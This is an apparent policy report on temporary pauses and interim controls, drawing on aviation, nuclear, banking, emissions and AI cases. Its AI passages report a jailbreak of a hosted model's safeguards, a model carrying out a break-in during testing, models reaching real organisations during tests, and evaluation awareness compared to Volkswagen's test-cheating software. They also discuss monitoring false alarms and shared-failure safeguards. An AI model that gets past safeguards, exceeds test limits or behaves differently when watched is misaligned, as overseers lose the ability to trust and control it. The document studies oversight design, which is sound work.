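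Irreversible harm is easiest to show for aircraft, because nobody can undo a crash. It was also a reasonable fear in 1974, because bacteria multiply and nobody could recall a strain that had spread. The case for irreversible harm is much weaker for most tuberculosis research, which is a good reason to doubt that a single pause should cover both tuberculosis and pandemic flu research.

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because the model ran on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, it can't take them back, so a pause before release matters more for an open-weight model. An attack using a hosted model can't be undone either, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials could reasonably reply that one gap in the safeguards might mean others, including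 some that exposed the full abilities of Mythos. They needed a wider search for jailbreaks to find out, because blocking the reported one would not show whether others existed.

Overseers learned what they needed fairly quickly when they could study a particular failure. Investigators of the 737 MAX had flight recordings, and the NRC had a damaged reactor and its operators. The virus review had to estimate the chance of a rare accident, which is much harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that serious accidents happen less than once in 1,000 laboratory-years takes about 3,000 laboratory-years without one, and a pause adds nothing to that total. Better data on small mistakes, such as torn gloves and spills, would help sooner, but laboratories can collect it only while some work continues. Participants at Asilomar handled a similar problem well by looking for safer methods when they could not measure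 the danger.

Overseers differed most in whom they could bind. Every major aviation authority grounded the 737 MAX within days, so airlines could not avoid the grounding by moving their aircraft abroad. The biologists of 1974 had no legal power, but they were a small group who depended on the same funders and journals, and Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. The June 2026 order applied to one company, and the virus pauses of 2014 and 2025 applied to federally funded research, which left out privately funded laboratories and most foreign ones. Huxiu reports that the US government wants to regulate private research too but needs Congress to pass a law.

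No case fully meets all three conditions. The grounding of the 737 MAX comes closest, and the gene-splicing moratorium met them well enough because its organisers chose a question they could answer. The virus pauses fall short on both knowledge and coverage. For Fable 5, the government could get an answer about the reported jailbreak in two weeks, but it had not shown that the jailbreak was unusually dangerous, and rival models stayed available.

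### If rivals carry on

A pause can move an activity instead of stopping it. If a share *d* of the activity moves to a rival where each unit is *r* times as dangerous, the remaining risk is *d* × *r* times the original. If 40 per cent moves to a rival that is twice as dangerous, the pause still removes 20 per cent of the risk. If the rival is three times as dangerous, the pause increases the risk by 20 per cent.

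Displacement did little harm when the 737 MAX was grounded, because airlines cancelled flights or used older aircraft with good safety records. It can do more harm in electricity generation. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that after the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants in 1985, coal plants replaced almost all of their output and air pollution rose near those coal plants. The closures came after the licensing pause, but delaying a reactor would have a similar effect wherever coal supplied the power instead.

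Long-lasting restrictions can also push researchers abroad. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, because US guidelines required the highest level of containment. A rival team working with Genentech produced human insulin first by building the gene from chemicals, a method that faced looser rules. This method avoided some of the suspected danger, so the restrictions moved part of the work to a safer technique as well as to another country.

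The evidence of displacement in June 2026 is suggestive but not conclusive. Four days after the order, Gordon (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it would help open models, including Chinese ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by mid-July Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But companies had already been moving to cheaper Chinese models, so the withdrawal may have had little to do with that ranking.

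Total use is also the wrong measure, because most people who switch models are harmless and the government needed to know whether attackers could do the same work elsewhere. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 security specialists argued in an open letter that attackers could, using GPT-5.5 or China's Kimi 2.7. An administration official said that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. Both could be right, because the specialists compared the abilities that the jailbreak had exposed, while the official compared the models' full abilities.

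Even if rivals are close behind, an overseer can gain from a short pause when it has a specific task to finish, such as repairing government systems. It can also extend the pause to other developers. According to the Center for American Progress, another US developer, OpenAI, limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, and officials cleared a broad release on 8 July. The pause did not cover Chinese developers.

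### Lost benefits and lost defences

Stopping a dangerous activity often stops useful work too. The security specialists' letter, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". A defender who finds a flaw often needs code that demonstrates it to judge how serious the flaw is and check whether a repair works. An attacker can use the same code to start building a weapon. The signatories had a professional interest in the tools, but their description of how defenders work is hard to dispute.

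This is a good reason to make exceptions for useful work, but a weaker reason not to pause at all. During the 2014 pause, the NIH let some projects resume, including work on mice that could be infected with MERS and used to test treatments. The 26 June licence exemption restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions while the public still had no access to Fable 5. Defenders outside the United States still had to wait. Releasing the stronger version first makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who has the model. The government could have granted the exemption on 12 June if it had already prepared a list of trusted users.

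### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Suppose an activity has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing an accident, and the accident would do 500 times as much harm as the activity does good in a month. The expected harm is five times the benefit, so the overseer should stop the activity. If engineers then reduce the chance to 0.01 per cent, the expected harm falls to a twentieth of the benefit and the activity should restart. But if nobody works to reduce the risk during the pause, the expected harm will still be five times the benefit a year later. The overseer must then either continue the pause indefinitely or accept a risk it had rejected.

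Some risks deserve a permanent ban, and the overseer should then say so and defend the ban. An overseer that wants a temporary pause has to organise research from the start, as Berg's group did in its original letter. The Commerce Department had a narrower task in June 2026, and Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI worked on it. But Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reported. His criticism is fair for the larger question of which models are safe to release, because two weeks of work on one jailbreak could not answer it.

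### Signs that a pause is failing

Repeated changes to the conditions for restarting are a warning sign, although new findings can justify a change. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 was undamaged and out of service for refuelling when Unit 2 melted down, but it did not restart until October 1985. The NRC first wanted to check that the owner had learned from the accident. Damaged steam-generator tubes, cheating by operators in their exams, and allegations of false leak records at Unit 2 then delayed the restart further. Each was a real concern, but together they kept an intact reactor idle for six and a half years. The FAA also found new faults in the 737 MAX, but it kept the same condition for restarting flights, which was that Boeing had to show the aircraft was safe. An overseer that adds a condition should be able to name the finding that justifies it.

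The changes in June 2026 are harder to justify from the public record. Officials first tied Fable 5's return to the state of the government's own defences, but Lutnick later tied it to Anthropic's safeguards and promises. The 2025 research pause has a more serious problem, because 40 projects still could not resume after the White House issued the policy that was supposed to allow the pause to end.

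A growing list of exemptions usually means that the overseer drew the original boundary badly. The NIH stopped about 20 projects in 2014 and later let roughly half of them continue. Either those projects were safe all along and lost months unnecessarily, or the exemptions let unsafe work continue. The NRC's low-power licences also allowed some activity to resume, but under a physical limit that applied to every new reactor. An overseer that grants exemptions one by one should look for a similar rule that covers them all, and rewrite the pause around it.

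The clearest sign that a pause is failing is that nobody can name the person responsible for ending it. That person needs a budget, access to what is being studied and a deadline for reporting findings. Staff who may have to repair a model or an aircraft should keep their access from the first day of the pause. The June order did not let Anthropic's foreign employees do so. If the deadline passes with no findings, the overseer should replace the people doing the work or narrow the question before extending the pause.

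## Temporary controls while the assessment is rebuilt

Many capability jumps don't justify stopping an activity, and some pauses have to end before a new assessment is ready. In both cases the overseer needs interim controls, such as the NRC's low-power reactor licences of 1980. Overseers have also set cautious limits, demanded extra safety margins, reduced the damage a failure could do, installed automatic stops and ordered companies to report accidents.

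### Reactor cooling limits in 1971

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated US nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975. In the 1960s, electricity companies began ordering much larger reactors. According to the NRC's history of the period, designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts in a few years, while operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less.

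The AEC had counted on the containment building to trap radioactive material if a reactor core melted. But bigger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core could break through the building. Safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes.

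In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water, but steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break. Nobody had predicted this result, so it cast doubt on the calculations the Atomic Energy Commission used to approve reactors. It didn't show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in so many ways.

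In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that took effect at once. The main limit concerned the cladding, the zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Very hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and it can then shatter when cold water reaches it. Each plant's owner had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after a pipe break. Some plants would have to run at lower power to meet the limit, but any that met it this way could stay open.

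The AEC then held 135 days of hearings, spread over a year and a half, on whether to keep the criteria. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) proposed lowering the cladding temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) because of experiments on brittle cladding. It also proposed a separate limit on oxidation, the cladding's reaction with steam. A later NRC technical paper explains that the two limits work together because hotter cladding becomes brittle after less oxidation. The AEC included both limits in the final rule, published in January 1974.

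The staff wanted existing plants to redo their calculations within four months. When owners submitted the results, they would also have to make any necessary operating changes, without waiting for the AEC to check the results. This was a sensible way to keep a slow review from delaying protection.

Critics led by Ralph Nader thought the interim criteria were too weak and asked the AEC to close 20 plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the judges found that the AEC had reasonable grounds to think the criteria provided it. They also pointed out that an agency could never hold hearings on better standards if it had to close plants whenever a witness criticized the existing ones. This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns, but it doesn't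 show that the first limit of 2,300°F was safe, and the AEC later judged that limit to be 100°F too high.

### Extra capital for trading losses

Banks must hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. Many calculate the amount from value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much they could lose in a bad but not extreme period. The 99 per cent VaR over ten trading days is the smallest amount that losses have no more than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in that time. A bank with a VaR of $10 million therefore expects to lose more than that in about one ten-day period in 100.

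Banks estimate VaR from past price movements, and the rules let them use as little as one year of data. After a calm year the estimate is low, even if the bank holds assets that would lose a lot in a crisis. By 2007 banks were also trading many new credit products whose risks VaR did not capture. In the financial crisis, most banks' trading losses were well above the minimum capital the rules required.

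The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, responded in July 2009. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) added a charge for stressed VaR. To calculate it, a bank takes the assets it holds now and applies price movements from a year of severe financial stress, such as 2007–08. The combined charge is:

capital = max(latest VaR, *m* × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, *m* × average stressed VaR)

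The averages cover the previous 60 business days, and *m* is at least 3. Suppose a bank's VaR stays at 10 and its stressed VaR at 25. Under the old rule, its charge would be 3 × 10 = 30. The new rule adds 3 × 25 = 75, for a total of 105.

In the Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book quantitative impact study* (2009), stressed VaR averaged 2.6 times ordinary VaR, close to the ratio in this example. The new charge raised capital requirements for trading risk by an average of 110.8 per cent, with a median of 63.2 per cent. The rise was smaller than in the example mainly because banks calculated part of that capital by other methods. Trading was a small part of most banks' business, so their total capital requirements rose by an average of only 4.6 per cent.

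Stressed VaR corrects for calm data by using prices from a worse year, but it still relies on the bank's own model, so it misses any risk the model leaves out. The Committee did not trust existing models to capture the risks of securitisations, which are securities backed by pools of loans, so it generally required fixed charges for them until it was satisfied with a method.

The simplest version of those charges depended on credit ratings. Banks had to hold capital equal to 1.6 per cent of a securitisation with the highest rating, or 3.2 per cent if it was built from other securitisations. But rating agencies had given their highest rating to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The Committee had replaced one discredited measurement with another, although the doubled charge provided some margin for error.

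The extra capital also came late. The Committee acted two years after the crisis began and initially gave banks until the end of 2010 to comply, so the charge could protect them only in a later crisis.

### Caps on bank payouts in 2020

Each year the Fed tests whether the largest US banks could survive a hypothetical recession. In the 2020 scenario, which it designed in late 2019, unemployment peaked at 10 per cent. By April 2020 actual unemployment had reached 14.7 per cent, so passing the test was little evidence that a bank could survive the actual recession.

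The Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) added three worse scenarios, with unemployment peaking between 15.6 and 19.5 per cent. In the one that hurt banks most, their aggregate main capital ratio fell from 12.0 to 7.7 per cent. A quarter of the banks fell to 4.8 per cent or lower, close to the 4.5 per cent minimum. The Fed didn't know which scenario was closest to the truth, or how well its models would work in such an unusual recession.

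On 25 June the Federal Reserve (2020) announced limits on what large banks could pay shareholders, because these payments mattered in every scenario. In the third quarter, the banks could not buy back their own shares, and their dividends could not exceed either the second-quarter amount or their average quarterly profit over the past year. Buybacks had recently made up about 70 per cent of what these banks paid shareholders.

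Suppose a bank earns $1 billion a quarter and normally pays out $400 million in dividends and $900 million in buybacks, so its capital shrinks by $300 million each quarter. Under the caps, it can still pay the dividend, but it keeps the other $600 million to absorb losses. This leaves the bank better able to survive if borrowers default, though it doesn't make them any more likely to repay.

*Do Payout Restrictions Reduce Bank Risk?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that the share of profits that the capped US banks paid out fell by half in 2020, and that their core capital rose by 5.8 per cent. In research for the Kansas City Fed, Marsh found that surprisingly strong income also raised capital, so the caps don't explain the whole increase.

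Shareholders bore much of the cost. *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk-Shifting* (Fringuellotti and Kroen, 2024) estimates that the announcement reduced the market value of the capped banks by $26 billion within minutes. When the Fed relaxed the caps in December, the banks' market value rose by $64 billion. The price of insuring the banks' debt against default fell slightly when the caps began and rose slightly after the Fed relaxed them, which suggests that investors thought the caps made the banks a little safer.

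The caps also seem to have made banks more cautious. Banks that had relied heavily on buybacks made smaller loans to risky companies than other capped banks did, and this difference reversed after December. The two groups' total lending did not differ significantly. Every bank in this comparison was under the caps, so the comparison can't show whether the caps reduced lending by all of them.

The Fed had to decide each quarter whether to renew the restrictions, but at first it set no condition for ending them. In December it allowed buybacks again, as long as a bank's total payouts did not exceed its average quarterly income. Officials said they still had no formula for deciding when to end the limits, according to American Banker's *Fed extends dividend restrictions after stress test results* (2020).

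The Federal Reserve (2021) finally set a clear condition in March. The caps would end after 30 June for each bank that kept enough capital in that year's stress test. A bank that fell short would stay under them for three more months, then face stricter limits if it still lacked capital. The Fed could have announced such a condition in June 2020, before it had designed the new test.

### Trading pauses after the crash of May 2010

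On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a penny. Computers were doing most of the trading, and prices could move faster than people could intervene. US markets already had circuit breakers that stopped all trading after a large fall, but they were not triggered because they required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent at its lowest point. Because they relied on an index, they could also miss the collapse of a single share.

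The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved rules five weeks later. If a share's price rose or fell by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, every US exchange would stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC (2010) limited the rules to companies in the S&P 500 index, as a pilot that would expire on 10 December. In September it added the companies in the larger Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds, and kept the same expiry date.

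An automatic stop is a good response to a jump in speed, because a supervisor who had to approve each pause would act too late. It also works without anyone knowing why the price moved, so it can stop trading for a bad reason. The first pause, in June 2010, followed mistaken trades in the Washington Post Company's shares that made the price appear to double.

That pause also revealed a flaw in the pilot, which could react only after a bad trade. The SEC extended the pilot several times and then replaced it with price bands. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the bands block trades more than 5 per cent away from recent prices for the larger companies and 10 per cent for others, with wider limits when markets open and close. The pilot gave the SEC experience to build on, but the repeated extensions show that six months was too short.

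### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving, as well as driver-assistance systems that can control steering and speed together. At the time, it had no established test of how safely a car could drive itself. A company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning of it if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without the 30-second rule, companies could have left out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

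The first data on driver assistance, covering less than a year, included 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas. We can't tell from these numbers which company's system was safest, because many Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while other manufacturers may never hear about a crash. NHTSA also didn't know how far people had driven with each system switched on. A company with 200 crashes in a billion miles would have a much better record than one with ten in ten million.

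Companies can also leave facts out of their reports. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An overseer that relies on company reports needs to check some of them against another source, such as police records or the vehicle's video.

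Crash reports help the overseer notice a pattern sooner and provide evidence for a recall or a better test, but they don't prevent the first accident of a new kind. NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025, giving companies five days to report instead of one and narrowing the range of crashes covered.

### Controls on advanced AI models

AI developers and governments have used similar controls since the spring of 2026, though for AI models it matters more who has access.

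| Control | What it protects against | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders | Attackers finding flaws first | Flaws that nobody repairs in time | Organisations without access stay exposed |
| Staged release | A problem reaching every user at once | Misuse, because early users are vetted | Most users wait longer |
| Usage monitoring | Repeated misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Copies running elsewhere | Less privacy and more blocked work |
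| Incident reports | Repeated failures that nobody connects | Incidents that nobody detects | Staff time and legal risk |
| Tighter security | Theft of a model, or a model reaching real systems during a test | Misuse by approved users | Slower research |

Project Glasswing, which gave JPMorgan early access to Mythos Preview, is the best-known example of access for defenders. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services and the chip company Nvidia among the other launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

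Finding flaws helps only if somebody repairs them. When Anthropic announced the project in April, developers had repaired less than 1 per cent of the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos had found, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. The number of flaws repaired is a better measure of progress than the number found. If partners find 1,000 flaws a month and repair 200, the backlog grows by 800 a month.

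Banks had unequal access to the model. JPMorgan had it from the start, but Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that British banks had not yet worked out how to get it. Smaller US banks were worried too. The gap also endangers banks with access, because they exchange payments and data with the others. An attacker can choose the weakest bank and may be able to disrupt stronger ones through it.

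Giving every small bank the model would increase the number of people who could misuse or leak it, and many small banks lack the staff to use it. Giving access to the companies that supply their software would often be better, since one repair can protect hundreds of banks. Broadridge, which supplies technology to financial firms, joined Glasswing in June. Bank supervisors could help by listing the suppliers that serve the most banks without access.

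In a staged release, the developer offers a model to a small group first and then to more people. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June, at the government's request. Early users can find accidents and faulty safeguards. But if none of them misuse the model, that is only weak evidence that the public won't, because the developer chose users who were unlikely to misuse it. Before moving to the next stage, the developer should also pay specialists to attack the model as criminals would.

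Monitoring can detect misuse that testers did not foresee, but only if reviewers can find it among the false alarms. Suppose users make 10 million requests and 100 of them are malicious. A filter that flags 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A person reviewing 200 flags a day would need about 500 days to check them all. Developers can reduce this work by looking for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, although that is more intrusive.

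Under NHTSA's order, the reporting deadline starts when a company learns about an incident. Such a deadline would have done little to speed up reporting of the break-in that one of Anthropic's models carried out in January, because Anthropic did not find it until August. AI developers should therefore also have to search their test records regularly and report how many they searched and which ones they left out.

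The other controls depend on security, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without filters, monitoring or a list of approved users. During tests, a developer can also isolate a model from the internet. The UK institute's July tests had internet access, which let the models reach real people and organisations. Isolation would have prevented this, but it also makes tests less realistic, so some tests may still need a few closely watched connections.

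### Designing an interim control

An interim control should not depend on the measurement that has just failed. The FAA's reminder to 737 MAX pilots after the first crash broke this rule, because it relied on them recognising the problem in time. The AEC's criteria partly broke it too, since owners used the kind of calculations that the Idaho tests had called into question to show that they met the temperature limit. The Fed's payout caps followed it well, because the Fed could check whether a bank had bought back shares without predicting the recession. If an AI test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the overseer should choose safeguards as though the model has it.

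The overseer should also be able to check the control easily. Anyone can see whether a bank has raised its dividend, and an exchange's computers can detect a 10 per cent price move at once. It is much harder to check how hot fuel cladding would get in a hypothetical accident, or whether a bank has carried out the kind of action plan the ECB required. For AI, an auditor can check a list of approved users or a server's internet connection much more easily than a promise that a model will behave safely.

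When the overseer isn't sure where to set a limit, it should err on the side of caution. How cautious it should be depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose each degree by which a temperature limit is too high causes *a* units of loss through harm, and each degree by which it is too low causes *b* units through lost output. The expected loss is lowest when the chance that the limit is too high equals *b* / (*a* + *b*). If each degree too high causes nine times as much loss as each degree too low, that chance should be 10 per cent.

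If engineers' best estimate is that a part fails at 1,000 degrees, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 50 degrees, the limit should be about 936 degrees. If better experiments reduced the standard deviation to 20 degrees, the limit could rise to about 974 degrees, even if the best estimate stayed the same. Explaining a limit this way gives companies a reason to pay for better evidence.

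Every interim control needs an expiry date and an exit condition. Without the condition, a control may end before anything has improved. It may also never end if it has no date, because nobody has to check whether the condition has been met. The SEC's pilot had a date, and the Fed's caps eventually had both. If letting a control lapse would be dangerous, the overseer can instead set a date for a public decision and keep the control in force until it decides.

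A regulator could govern early access to an AI model with a rule such as: "Only approved defenders may use the model's full cyber abilities until 30 June. The limit ends sooner if the listed suppliers have repaired 95 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them by 1 March. To extend it, the regulator must publish the number repaired, its reasons and a new date." Nobody has tested this rule, and 95 per cent is only an illustration. The regulator could check whether suppliers had reached the threshold by counting repairs, without a new test of the model.

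### How a temporary control becomes permanent

The final rule kept three of the AEC's four interim criteria, with changes in wording. The *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) explains that the limits on temperature and oxidation were substitutes for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water could still cool. Those limits have influenced how laboratories test fuel ever since. US companies now want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and heavily used fuel can break up and spill out of its cladding in an accident. Cladding temperature doesn't directly measure that danger.

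The US rule is also written for particular materials. In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still referred to cladding made of zircaloy or ZIRLO, two types of zirconium alloy. To interpret tests of newer alloys, Hache and Chung went back to the records of the 1973 hearing to find out what the limits were based on (*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, 2001). An overseer can save its successors this trouble by writing down why it chose a limit and what evidence would justify changing it.

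Basel's stressed VaR charge also lasted far longer than a stopgap should, because its replacement took many years. A temporary control that seems to work can easily stay too long, because companies have already paid to comply with it and an official who removes it will be blamed if something goes wrong. Some temporary controls deserve to become permanent, as the price bands for shares did in 2019. The overseer should make that decision openly, after comparing the control with the alternatives.

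### When a control gives false comfort

When the AEC issued its interim criteria, its director of regulation, Harold Price, told reporters he was "confident" that emergency cooling systems would perform adequately. The AEC had tried to keep the failed tests quiet, and had even withheld information from its congressional oversight committee, because it wanted to avoid a public argument that might delay new plants. When the results became known, even friendly observers complained, and the hearings further damaged the AEC's credibility.

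The AEC had also been moving money away from LOFT, a test reactor that could have provided better evidence on emergency cooling. In November 1974 the AEC's safety advisers, the ACRS (1974), reminded it that the aim was reliable cooling systems rather than good calculations. LOFT did not run its first emergency cooling test with nuclear fuel until December 1978. The cladding stayed far below the limit, so the calculations had probably been cautious enough, but the AEC and then the NRC had relied on them for seven years before anyone could check them this way.

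Having many controls can also give an overseer false confidence. If two safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If they rely on the same filter and always fail together, 10 per cent get through, no matter how many such safeguards the developer adds. Before relying on several controls, the overseer should find out which parts they share, then switch off one shared part in a test and measure how many attacks the remaining controls stop.

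## Building, checking and adopting a replacement

While interim controls limit risk, the overseer has to build the assessment that will replace them. It should first find out why the old one failed, because different failures need different repairs. Harder questions can fix a test on which everybody scores near the maximum, but they don't help if the subject can tell it is being tested. The overseer should then write down which decision the new assessment has to inform and which results would change that decision. A vehicle certifier might write that a car may not go on sale if it exceeds the emissions limit on ordinary roads.

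Next, the overseer checks the new test on cases where it knows the answer. The test should fail products that turned out to be dangerous and pass products with a long safe record. An overseer with too few dangerous cases can make some, for example by asking engineers to rig a car to cheat on the test. If the test misses a planted fault, it isn't ready. Even if it finds every planted fault, it may still miss faults nobody thought to plant.

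The overseer then gives the old and new tests to the same subjects for a trial period. If both tests give the same verdict on 180 of 200 cars, engineers will learn most from the other 20, because one of the tests must be wrong about each of them. Outsiders should review the design and the trial results before any decision depends on them.

The last step is to change over on a single date, when the new test takes effect, the old one lapses and the interim controls end. If these happen on different days, companies may have to satisfy two sets of rules at once, or neither. The date should depend on the new test passing its checks, and the controls should stay until it does.

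### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

Before 2015, US regulators approved diesel cars mainly on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests by tracking the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had run. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls on fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million US cars.

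Outsiders found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars carrying portable measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road and that the equipment didn't simply read too high.

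Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September.

A week later the EPA sent manufacturers a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. The EPA didn't describe the tests, so engineers could not program a car to recognise them. It also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production vehicles on request, which makes it harder to prepare a special car for the test.

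The EPA could act this fast because its regulations already allowed such tests. It had that power throughout the seven years that the software misled it (Daly and Krisher, 2015), but it lacked a reason to look. The West Virginia results should have given it that reason sooner.

Unpredictable tests work well against frequent cheating but are less effective when cheating is rare. Volkswagen's cars polluted on nearly all drives, so testing one or two random drives would have been enough to catch them. The EPA would need to test 22 random drives to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a car that cheats on a tenth of its drives. AI evaluators could use the same method against evaluation awareness by drawing their tests from a model's ordinary work.

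### Europe's road test and its tolerance

European officials had started work on a road test in 2011, after finding that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The car carries equipment that measures its emissions as it drives on public roads. From 2016 manufacturers had to run the test and report the results, but faced no penalty for high emissions. From September 2017 new models had to pass both the road test and the laboratory test.

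European law limited a diesel car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The European Commission multiplied this limit by a factor for the road test and later reduced the factor.

| Start date for new models | Factor | Limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020, as planned in 2016 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| January 2020, as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | About 114 mg/km |
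| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

EUbusiness reported that the Commission justified the tolerance by citing statistical and technical uncertainties. Courthouse News describes the tolerance as a concession to industry pressure. Both explanations are plausible, because part of the tolerance allowed for errors in the portable equipment and the rest gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

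If the equipment can read as much as 43 per cent too high, a car that emits exactly 80 milligrams could measure 114, and the tolerance stops it from failing unfairly. But when the equipment reads correctly, a car that emits 114 also passes, so the tolerance resolves all the uncertainty in the manufacturer's favour. If the error is random, averaging four drives would halve it, and a limit of about 97 would then give the same protection against unfair failure. Averaging would not reduce an error that raises every reading.

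Even the first on-road limit, 168 milligrams per kilometre, was a large improvement if regulators enforced it. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern diesel cars emitted roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre on the road, about seven times the European limit of 80. That limit applied only in the laboratory, so a looser limit that applied to real driving would protect people better.

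Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerance in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission "did not have the power" to amend the limits, as DW reported. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the tolerance stayed in force. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) reports that the cities lost on appeal because they had no right to sue. They had argued that the regulation stopped them from restricting polluting cars, but the court found that it did not, so it didn't directly concern them.

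The court therefore never decided whether the Commission could relax the limit. The Commission could have avoided much of this dispute by setting two allowances, one for measurement error, which would shrink as equipment improved, and one for redesign, which would end on a fixed date. It could then have asked the EU's legislators, who had set the limit of 80, to approve the second.

### The trading-book reform

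Bank regulators designed a replacement for the stressed value-at-risk charge of 2009 and then struggled to adopt it. Value-at-risk does not show how bad the worst losses could be. Two banks that each have a 1 per cent chance of losing over $10 million have the same value-at-risk, even if one would then lose $11 million and the other $80 million. The Basel Committee's Fundamental Review of the Trading Book instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases.

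The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) sets out most of the reform's history.

| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Basel Committee adopts the reform | Banks had too little capital for trading losses in 2008 |
| December 2017 | Central bank governors and heads of supervision ask for a review | Technical faults in the calibration |
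| January 2019 | Committee publishes the final version, with a start in January 2022 | Review complete |
| March 2020 | Start moves to January 2023 | COVID-19 |
| July 2024 | EU start moves from January 2025 to January 2026 | No clear US plans |
| June 2025 | EU start moves to January 2027 | Other countries still behind |
| June 2026 | EU keeps the 2027 start but offsets capital increases until the end of 2029 | US delays and differences from the standard |

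By 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone the reform, so it let any bank whose requirement would rise apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. If the old rules require 100 and the new ones 130, the bank multiplies the new figure by about 0.77 and holds 100. The benchmark is the old rules as they stood on 8 July 2024, according to *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026). A stopgap from 2009 could therefore still affect some European banks' capital twenty years later.

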